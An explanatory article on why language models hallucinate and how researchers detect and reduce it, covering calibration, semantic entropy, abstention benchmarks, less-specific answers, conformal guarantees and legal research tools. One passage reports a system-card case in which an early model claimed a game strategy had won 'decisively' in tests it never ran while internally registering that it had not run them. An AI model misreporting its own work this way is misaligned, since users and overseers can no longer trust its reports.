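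Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as Llama 2's corrected scores on case law showed. Researchers measure that separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

### Signals that a model is guessing

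Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two ways of having a model assess itself. In the first, the model answered a question, then was shown its answer and judged whether it was true. The researchers took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. In the second, they trained the model to estimate its chance of success before it answered. To make the training labels, they collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right.

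Both methods gave useful predictions, and self-assessment generally improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. The advance estimate also rose when the prompt included a document with the answer, so it seems to have reflected whether the model had the information, not only how hard the question looked. But estimates trained on trivia were less well calibrated on other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming. They might also be less well calibrated on paragraph numbers, which the study did not test.

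#### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach needs no extra training. If a model has learned an answer, it should give the same one every time, whereas guesses should vary. The difficulty is that the same answer can come in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers, have a language model group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

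semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all name the second paragraph of an article, the entropy is 0. If eight name the second paragraph and two the first, it is 0.50, and if the answers split into groups of four, three and three, it is 1.09. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that did not group answers by meaning.

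Agreement shows that an answer is stable but not that it is true, so it misses errors that a model repeats, such as GPT-4's wrong answers about who wrote Supreme Court opinions. It is also less informative when there are few possible answers. Two random guesses at a birthday agree one time in 365, but two random guesses at a paragraph in a three-paragraph article agree a third of the time.

A check on quotations has to compare the words themselves rather than group answers by meaning. If a model worded a provision in ten ways that all meant the same, the entropy would be zero, even though at most one version could be the exact text.

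#### Questioning a model about its own references

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of agreement to scholarly references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had models produce titles of papers on 200 computing topics. In fresh conversations, they then asked directly whether each paper existed and, as an indirect test, asked several times who had written it. Models tended to name the same authors each time if the paper was real, and different ones if they had invented it. Both kinds of question helped expose invented titles, and the two together worked better than either alone.

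Indirect questions matter because a model asked directly whether a source is real may confirm what it has already written. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether the invented *Varghese* decision was a real case, and it replied that it was. Asking in several new conversations which judge wrote the opinion might have produced different names.

This test is less reliable for rare sources, because a model may also name different authors for a real paper that it barely knows. Inconsistent answers are therefore better evidence of invention for a supposedly famous paper than for an obscure one. The test can also miss an invented paper if the model credits it to the same prominent researcher every time. Consistent answers about authorship are no evidence that the page numbers are right, so checking those would require separate repeated questions.

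#### When a familiar name switches off caution

Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features became active at the names of athletes, films, cities and songs that the model knew facts about, and others at names it did not know. Artificially strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model decline questions about familiar subjects, and strengthening a "known" one made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

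*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a colleague, the model declined. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall what he had written.

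Something similar could happen with a well-known legal code. If the words "Civil Code" suppress a model's tendency to decline, it would give a paragraph number even if it had never learned one. The name of an obscure statute would suppress that tendency less, so the model would be more likely to say it doesn't know. This extrapolates from experiments on a few kinds of subject in models that are small or no longer current, and nobody seems to have tested it on legal provisions.

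A better internal signal would not prevent every fabrication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain English. In one coding session, an early version of the model had no way to run code but reported that a strategy for a computer game had won "decisively" in its tests. The tool's translation at that point included "never actually ran it in the session".

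This is an easier case than a forgotten page number, because the conversation showed that no test had taken place. The example also came from transcripts that the researchers' monitoring had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common such fabrication is. Still, it suggests that a model can register that it is making something up and present it as fact anyway.

### Does recognition mislead most on details?

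*KGHaluBench* comes close to testing this because it scores recognition and detail separately. Each question asks for a short overview of a subject drawn at random from Wikidata and names three facts to include. For the actor Robin Williams, the facts might be occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the reply with a description of the subject to judge whether the model is writing about the right thing. If it is, the program checks the three facts.

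Larger models improved more at recognition than at detail. The share of attempted answers that failed the first check fell from 55% among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% among the larger commercial models. The error rate on facts fell from about 52% to 27%. The larger models still had at least one fact wrong or missing in about 59% of the replies that reached the second check. The share of replies with exactly one such fact rose from about 34% to 40%. These errors are probably the hardest to notice, since everything else in the reply is right.

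These results fit the idea that recognizing a subject leads models to answer questions about details they haven't learned, but don't establish it. The program counts a fact as wrong if the reply leaves it out, so a model that described Williams accurately and said it didn't know the children's names would lose the same point as one that invented them. The first check is also lenient, because it only requires the reply to resemble the description, and a model could pass by confusing the subject with a similar one.

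The abstention figures have the same limitation, because the benchmark records an abstention only when a model declines the whole question. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of questions and GPT-4.1 declined 0.3%, yet Sonnet's error rate on facts was higher, at 33% compared with 29%. We might expect Sonnet to do better on the questions it answered if it had been declining the subjects it knew too little about. But GPT-5 mini also declined about half of the questions, and its error rate was 28%, well below the 38% of GPT-4.1 mini, which declined almost none. Models differ in how much they know as well as in how cautious they are, so these comparisons can't show whether models decline the questions they know too little to answer.

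Scoring each fact as right, wrong or acknowledged as missing would help separate the two explanations. If recognizing a subject stops models from being cautious, they should rarely acknowledge a missing fact about a familiar subject.

### How often do current models decline?

In the AA-Omniscience test, Jackson and colleagues precede each question with an instruction to answer only if confident, and tell models that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Even so, 35 of the 36 models in the first round, in November 2025, attempted at least 65% of the questions. Only three of the 36 gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

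Scores have since risen a great deal, largely because models know more. When Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 is a more extreme case. Its 57% accuracy was once the highest on the test, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly.

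The same calculation works for two later models, using Artificial Analysis' results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Artificial Analysis' current ones for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

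Wrong answers fell by two-thirds from the first row to the last, while the share of questions that models declined or got partly right hardly changed. This comparison is approximate. The published scores are rounded, so the last column could be off by several points, and the Fable 5.2 figures come from a revised test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. When Fable 5.2 lacks the answer, it still seems to guess wrongly more often than it declines.

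Google's Gemini 4 models show that much more caution is possible. Two of them, Carbon and Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right, compared with 91% for the earlier Gemini 3 Flash, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. However, the two Gemini 4 models seem to have less knowledge than Fable 5.2. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Since they gave so few wrong answers, they must have got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. Users might prefer Fable 5.2 if they can check its answers and Gemini 4 if they can't.

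A model can have a low hallucination rate without being able to judge its own knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had 1% on the original test. Models this small presumably know few of the answers and decline nearly everything.

#### Newer models are not always more cautious

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the same test, giving more right answers and more wrong ones for about the same net score. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Both can rise together because a guess still raises the expected score if it is more likely right than wrong.

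Small differences between published rates mean little, because how a model is tested can affect its score as much as the model itself. Anthropic reports a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions, while Artificial Analysis reports 43 on the full test for Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model. Part of the gap may come from Fable's safeguards, which pass some questions to a weaker model (9% of them with Fable 5). The prompts or grading may also have differed.

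Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that, within a day, OpenAI had changed the reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. Astra is unlikely to have improved that much in that time, so the change presumably reflects how OpenAI measured or reported the rate.

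#### Declining the right questions

Users need a model to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the others. *Know2Guess* (2026) tests this in small open models by mixing questions that a model should answer with questions it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have.

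Mistral Small 3.2 was much better at declining the right questions. It declined 94% of those it should have and only 4% of the others. But it got just 44% of the others right, so roughly half of its answers to them were wrong. It could identify questions that the benchmark's designers had marked for abstention, but it was poor at recognizing the limits of its own knowledge.

Jung and Gonen found an especially wide gap for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, between asking whether an invented term exists and asking about it. At its lowest reasoning setting, the model accepted 4% of invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed, but failed to abstain 73% of the time when asked where they came from. With more reasoning, the second figure fell to 44%. These rates exclude replies that ran too long to reach a final answer. Asking whether a source exists before asking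 what it contains might therefore prevent some fabrication.

Training on a professional field doesn't reliably help models abstain. SaulLM-7B, a legal model, failed to abstain on 90% of Jung and Gonen's questions about invented legal terms, while the general model they compared it with failed on 64%. Of two medical models, one did much better than its general counterpart and the other did worse. One possible explanation is that specialised training makes a field's vocabulary more familiar without teaching the model which combinations of words are real terms.

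### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

Models become less confident about rarer subjects, but apparently not by enough. *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more accurate and more confident on popular knowledge, and that their confidence matched their correctness better there. The strongest predictor of both this match and accuracy was how often the subject of the question appeared together with the answer.

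GPT-4 showed the same pattern when asked for case citations. It declined more often for district courts than for the Supreme Court, but the citations it did give for district courts were still more often false.

Claude Mythos Preview, a much newer model, seems to adjust better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for it in April 2026, reports about 70% accuracy on two tests of general knowledge. A third test, ECLeKTic, covers more obscure facts, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The model said it was unsure on 55% of these questions and answered 12% incorrectly. If the rest were right, its accuracy was about 33%, less than half that on the other two tests, and about 27% of its attempted answers were wrong. ECLeKTic is in 12 languages and partly measures whether a model can use in one language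 what it learned in another, so rarity isn't the only reason for the lower accuracy.

There is much less evidence on specificity. Jackson and colleagues excluded questions about page numbers and publication details, except in fields such as law, where section numbers are part of the subject. *KGHaluBench* asks for details but marks a model wrong for leaving out a detail it doesn't know. No published study appears to vary both the rarity of the source and the precision of the request while recording how confident the model is.

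The work on recognition suggests that, if familiar names suppress caution, such a study might find that a model's confidence depends too much on how well known the source is and too little on how precise the detail is. The next table combines the accuracy figures from the earlier citation example with invented confidence levels for a model of this kind.

| Request | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
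| Famous law: law and article | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Famous law: law, article and paragraph | 38% | 80% | 42 points |
| Obscure law: law and article | 28% | 40% | 12 points |
| Obscure law: law, article and paragraph | 11% | 35% | 24 points |

This model makes the most mistakes on the obscure law but gives the least warning about paragraphs of the famous one. Someone who had learned to distrust it on obscure subjects would still be misled by its mistakes about those paragraphs. Researchers could test for this pattern with provisions that range from famous to obscure, asking for the law, the article and the paragraph in separate conversations and requesting a confidence estimate each time.

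### What do developers tell models to do?

In August 2024, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps, the instructions that precede every conversation. In the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model that if a user asked about something so obscure that the information was "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", it should end its reply with a reminder that it might hallucinate. If the model cited particular articles, papers or books, it was to add that it had no search tool or database and that the user should check the citations.

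A fact that appears only once is a warning sign under the rule on obscurity, as it is with the singleton rate. But to follow the rule, Claude had to judge how rare a fact was, which is hardest for the subjects it knows least about.

The February 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was stricter about references on niche topics. Claude was to explain what it knew without citing particular works, and to tell the user that it could not provide such references without search or a database. The May 2025 prompts for the first Claude 4 models had none of these warnings. By then the apps could search the web, so a fixed statement that Claude had no search tool would often have been wrong.

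Developers now also state broader principles. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the equivalent document, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

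By this ranking, adding a warning to a right answer makes it less useful. These principles tie the warning to the model's confidence, whereas the 2024 prompts tied it to the type of question. They can cover an uncertain paragraph number in a famous law, which is neither an obscure topic nor a citation to a book or paper. But they work only as well as the model judges its own uncertainty, and Opus 5's confident guesses show that a model can fall short of them.

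### General and specific warnings

A general warning, such as "these citations may be wrong", covers every invented citation, but it also covers the real ones, so it doesn't help a reader decide which to check. If a model gives 100 citations and has invented 20, a reader who takes the warning seriously has to look up all 100.

Suppose instead that the model flags 25 citations as doubtful, and 15 of these are invented. The reader can find three-quarters of the invented citations by checking a quarter of the total. The other 75 citations still include five invented ones, or about 7%, and the reader may trust them too much because they aren't flagged.

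If the model flagged 25 citations at random, on average only five would be invented. The unflagged citations would be no safer than the full list, but they would look safer. Specific warnings are therefore better only if the model is more confident in correct citations than in wrong ones; otherwise, a general warning is more honest.

The 2024 prompts fell between these two approaches. A model that warns only about obscure topics gives no warning when its knowledge of a famous source is imprecise, and one that warns about every reference gives the same warning for a landmark paper as for an unknown one. A warning about the specific detail would be more useful in both cases. For example, a model could say that Article 1062 governs joint marital property but that it is unsure which paragraph applies, or it could cite the article without a paragraph.

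How a model words its doubt also affects whether readers act on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI system that could be wrong. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The experiment did not include citations. Readers who see the same hedge on every reference may learn to ignore it.

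Software could also flag details without relying on the model to report uncertainty, by asking for each page or paragraph number several times in new conversations and marking the ones that change. This would multiply the computation needed for each reply and miss any error that the model repeats. For numbers with only a few possible values, several matching answers would still be weak evidence that the detail is right.

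## Can a model give a less specific answer instead of a wrong one?

When a model is uncertain of a paragraph number, it can cite just the article instead of guessing the number or refusing to answer. The broader answer is always at least as likely to be true as the more specific one, and unlike a refusal, it gives the reader somewhere to look.

### Giving credit for broader answers

When asked for the birthday of the economist Mark Bils, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in different replies. He was born on 1 December 1958, so every reply had the right year but the wrong day and month. A test that accepts only the full date gives no credit for getting the year right.

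Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built GRANOLA QA, a test with correct answers at different levels of specificity. They took 12,452 questions, such as where a person was born or who wrote a book, and looked up short Wikidata descriptions of the people and things involved. Google's PaLM 2 model then used these descriptions to list correct answers from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. Questions have 2.9 answers on average. The researchers checked 358 answers by hand and found them all true, although a few were trivial or no broader than the previous answer.

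The test has two scores. Accuracy is the share of attempted questions on which the model's answer matches any item on the list. Informativeness gives less credit for items further down:

credit = e<sup>−λ(i − 1)</sup>

Here i is the answer's position on the list, and λ sets how fast the credit falls. With λ at 0.5, answers in the first three positions get 1, 0.61 and 0.37 credit. Wrong answers and refusals get none.

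Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to produce broader answers. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and a language model then states what the answers have in common. The three dates for Bils become "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the reply is that the model doesn't know.

For ordinary answers, accepting the broader items raised accuracy by only about 5 points, since the models nearly always gave the most specific kind of answer. For the combined answers, it raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. That figure compares two ways of scoring the same answers, so it isn't a 20-point improvement over ordinary answering. The results for the smaller of the two PaLM 2 models show the actual trade, with approximate figures:

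| | Correct, most specific | Correct, broader | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Combined answers | 37% | 20% | 36% | 7% |

Wrong answers fell by 14 points and correct answers of any kind rose by 7, but the model gave fewer precise correct answers. By these figures, the combined answers are more informative overall only if a broader answer is worth more than about half of a precise one.

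The extra credit for broader answers mattered most for rare subjects. Accuracy on the exact answer dropped steeply for subjects with fewer Wikipedia page views, but accuracy levelled off when correct answers at any level of detail counted. Exact-match tests therefore miss some of the correct information models can give about obscure subjects, because they score an answer with the right decade the same as a wrong one. Software that compares answers by meaning doesn't fix this. One such program gave correct but broader answers an average score of 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26.

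Some of this apparent knowledge is probably guesswork, as with PopQA's questions about countries. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that broader answers are easier to guess. Testing how well a model answers from a subject's name alone would show how much of the levelling off comes from guessing.

### Replacing doubtful claims in a longer text

A biography contains dozens of facts, and a model may know some of them well and others hardly at all. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, therefore adjust each claim separately, in a method they call selective abstraction:

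1. The model writes its answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of broader versions and rates those too. "March 3, 1920" might become "March 1920", "1920", "the 1920s" and "the 20th century".
4. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, drops the claim if no version qualifies, and joins the results into a new text.

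They tested GPT-5.2, two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models on the 183 biographies from Min and colleagues' test and on 76 prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on 38 subjects. An automated checker searched Wikipedia for support for each claim.

To measure how much content survived, they estimated how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − ln(number of things that fit the claim) ÷ ln(number of things of that type)

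Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

Goren and colleagues then varied the threshold and averaged the error rate over the different amounts of information kept. For GPT-5.2's biographies, this average was 11.6% when they deleted doubtful claims and 7.5% when they replaced them with broader ones, a 36% reduction. Across the five models, the reduction averaged 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

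The separate editing step seems to matter. When the researchers instead told models to match the detail of their answers to their uncertainty, the error rate for the same amount of information was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. The series of broader versions matters less, since having the model rewrite each doubtful claim just once came within 7% to 8% of the full method on average.

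A similar method brought a much smaller gain over deletion in Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, and the available evidence supported 92.3% of its 11,705 claims. The researchers compared three remedies:

| Remedy | Claims left | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% |
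| Broaden doubtful claims, or delete them | 11,085 | 98.7% |

Withholding whole answers discarded over a third of the claims and was no more reliable than the other methods. Broadening kept about 260 claims that deletion would have removed, but left about 17 more unsupported claims than deletion did. It had little room to do better, because GPT-5.4 made few errors and each claim had only one broader version. Goren and colleagues' average also includes strict thresholds, which affect much more of the text.

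A model can also learn to adjust how much detail it gives as it writes. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model on answers with the least certain content removed. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none from the same model without this training.

### A doubtful paragraph citation

None of these experiments covered legal citations to articles and paragraphs, but the method carries over easily because such citations already have levels. Suppose a model has to cite the rule on joint marital property. The confidences and points below are invented. A correct answer at each broader level earns 60% of the points of the level before, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a refusal scores 0.

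| Answer | Confidence | Points if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1062, paragraph 2 | 45% | 1 | −0.10 |
| Civil Code, Article 1062 | 85% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Civil Code, book on marriage and family | 96% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Civil Code | 99% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 80%, the model cites Article 1062, the answer with the highest expected score. At 90%, it names only the book on marriage and family. At 40%, it gives the paragraph and is wrong more often than not.

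A fixed threshold can be too cautious. If the model were 75% confident in the paragraph, the precise citation would have an expected score of 0.50, but the model would still withhold it under the 80% threshold. With this scoring, the paragraph is worth giving once confidence in it passes 68%. Someone who can easily check the citation might accept a lower threshold, and someone who will file it without reading it should want a higher one.

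For a quotation, the natural broader answer is a paraphrase without quotation marks, which makes no claim about the exact words.

All of this depends on the model's confidence being roughly accurate, since a threshold can't filter out wrong paragraph numbers that the model gives with high confidence.

### What does a statistical guarantee cover?

One way around unreliable confidence is to set the threshold using the model's record on answers people have already checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about the model. They count a statement as correct if it follows from the reference answer, so "Kentucky" is correct if the reference gives a particular farm in Kentucky as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace.

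Suppose we have 99 checked answers. For each one, we find the lowest threshold at which no false claim survives, either at that threshold or at any higher one. We sort these 99 thresholds and apply the 90th to new answers. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among them, so the 90th is high enough at least 90% of the time. In general, with n checked answers and a permitted failure rate of α, we use the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounded up.

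The method guarantees that at least 90% of answers contain no false claims. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but when confidence scores are poor, a threshold high enough to remove the false claims also removes many true ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto describe their method as backing off to less specific statements, though in practice it deletes claims instead of rewording them. Deleting about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share with no false claim from less than a third to about 80%. All that remained of one athlete's biography was an admission of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. The experiments used only 50 questions from each of three datasets.

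Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, reword answers to make them less specific. They collected 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from a small Llama model and grouped similar answers into larger and larger sets. GPT-4o then wrote a statement broad enough to cover each set, and they used questions with checked answers to determine how large the set had to be. They report that this made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. However, their grader didn't penalise vague answers, so the result mainly shows how much accuracy a model can gain by being vague.

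#### Why the guarantee can fail for rare subjects

These guarantees hold on average over questions like those in the checked set. Suppose 90% of those questions concern well-known subjects and 10% concern obscure ones. If 94% of the filtered answers on well-known subjects are free of errors, but only 54% of those on obscure subjects are, the average is 90%. The guarantee holds, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets errors in nearly half of the answers.

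Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5. They aimed for at most three false claims each in 90% of the biographies and grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. With Mohri and Hashimoto's method, reliability was substantially lower for people with fewer page views, whom training text probably covers less. Only 1.5% of the people had fewer than 100 views in a month, so their results hardly affected the average.

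Their remedy varies the threshold with the subject's popularity, so that the guarantee holds within each popularity group. It met the target for both rare and popular subjects, but it removed more claims about the rare ones. It also requires enough checked answers about rare subjects, and those answers are the hardest to check.

Another option is to keep the content and accept a weaker guarantee that it is correct. GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine lost nearly all its content under a 90% guarantee. Cherian and colleagues could keep almost all of it by lowering the guarantee to 63%, and the probabilities they reported for such answers matched the observed results well.

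The same problem could arise with specificity. A threshold set on requests for articles would not be guaranteed to work for requests for paragraphs, nor would one set on the Civil Code for an obscure statute. But the failure need not be severe. When Goren and colleagues set thresholds on LongFact and applied them to biographies, error rates were worse than on LongFact but still broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones.

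### Useless, false and evasive answers

A vague enough statement is nearly always true and tells the reader nothing. When Jiang and colleagues demanded more certainty about the birthday of a man named Miguel Díaz, their system replaced 8 May 1994 with 1994, and then with "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is barely meaningful. Goren and colleagues' biography of the film director George Cukor, at the strictest setting shown, includes the statement that he was an older adult at the end of his life.

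Scoring informativeness as well as accuracy discourages such answers, and a moderate threshold avoids most of them. To test whether edited answers were still useful, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 of them with the originals, unlabeled. It preferred the edited version in 58 cases and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. (A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with it on 25.) But for answers from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models tested, it preferred the original 12 times and the edited version only 3 times. In many of these cases, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. The method may therefore improve accurate models' answers only if it changes just the few details most likely to be wrong.

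A broader answer can also be false. Asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the Llama model answered Kyiv, which was wrong, and the broader answer, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was wrong too. Removing detail helps only when the more general part of the answer is right. In the test on Thai statutes, most invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, so dropping the section number would not have made them true. Dropping the page numbers from a reference to a nonexistent paper wouldn't make it real either.

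The method also misses errors when the model has high confidence in them. In the original biography, gpt-oss-20b wrote that Cukor was born on 4 August 1899 and died on 11 August 1993. With a threshold of 75, the method changed the birth date to "the 1890s", which is correct because Cukor was born in July 1899. It did not change the date of death, which was ten years too late.

A less specific answer can also be evasive. A reader who sees "the 1890s" can't tell whether the exact year was uncertain or just unnecessary. The model can avoid this by saying which detail is uncertain. Goren and colleagues similarly recommend telling readers where the method has removed detail.

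A less specific answer is not always enough. A lawyer filing a brief may have to cite the exact page of a decision, and would then have to find it themselves. Finding the right passage takes a minute in a three-paragraph article but can take much longer in a long judgment. Even so, a missing page number is better than a wrong one, because the lawyer can see that it is missing but may not notice an error.

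## Does giving the model the source text solve the problem?

A model that can read China's Civil Code doesn't need to have memorised Article 1062. Retrieval should help most with rare sources, because an obscure statute is no harder to look up and read than a famous one. In Kandpal and colleagues' trivia test, people who had the relevant text did best on the rarest questions. But retrieval depends on the search finding the right text, and on the text showing where each passage comes from. In tests, systems with access to sources invent fewer of them, but still cite real sources that don't support the claim and give wrong page numbers.

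### Legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), the two companies that dominate American legal research, released AI tools that search their databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; first posted in May 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 preregistered questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

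| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | 17% | over 60% | over 40% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |

The last column, derived from the others, shows that the first two tools differed in reliability. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of practice guides and similar documents, so it often found nothing to base an answer on. GPT-4, answering the same questions without source documents, hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so access to Westlaw's databases lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points.

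These rates combine two kinds of error. One is fabrication in the narrow sense, as when Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The other is a wrong answer linked to a real source. Lexis+ AI applied a legal standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and it linked to a real case, still in force, that described the old standard. LexisNexis's advertising was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that the same would be true of a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every reply.

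A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described errors of the second kind in practice, saying that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the principles attributed to them.

#### Newer tests

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Newer results are scarce because researchers publish tests of legal AI slowly while the products change fast, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes.

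The best newer evidence is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same two companies' tools for comparing the laws of all 50 states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% that answering yes to every question would have scored.

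Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules in the survey, but half of its yes answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules. One question was whether a state can deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, typically because it had found a real law about something similar, such as deducting child support.

Some of the errors came from how the products handle requests. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, half of its answers to 24 questions changed, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

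STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83% on the full test. It keeps each provision together with its place in the statute, the definitions that apply to it and the provisions it refers to. The researchers then checked STARA's apparent errors by hand and found 135 laws that the government lawyers had missed, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 83% is the fairer comparison. Westlaw's score would probably have risen less, since only 5 of the 47 apparent false positives they checked from Westlaw were correct.

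### With the right statute in the prompt

A research tool can find the wrong text or misread the right one. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the search step by putting the statute in the prompt. They used AI models to write legal problems and reference answers based on Canadian federal law, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve such problems. The test had 195 problems from statutes not in the training set.

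| | Without the statute | With the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Sections in the reference answers that the model cited | 16.5% | 78.1% |
| Sections the model cited that were in the reference answers | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Quotations that could not be traced to the statute | 83.2% | 19.5% |

The original model, without the extra training, also improved when it had the text. The share of reference sections it cited rose from 9.8% to 57.9%.

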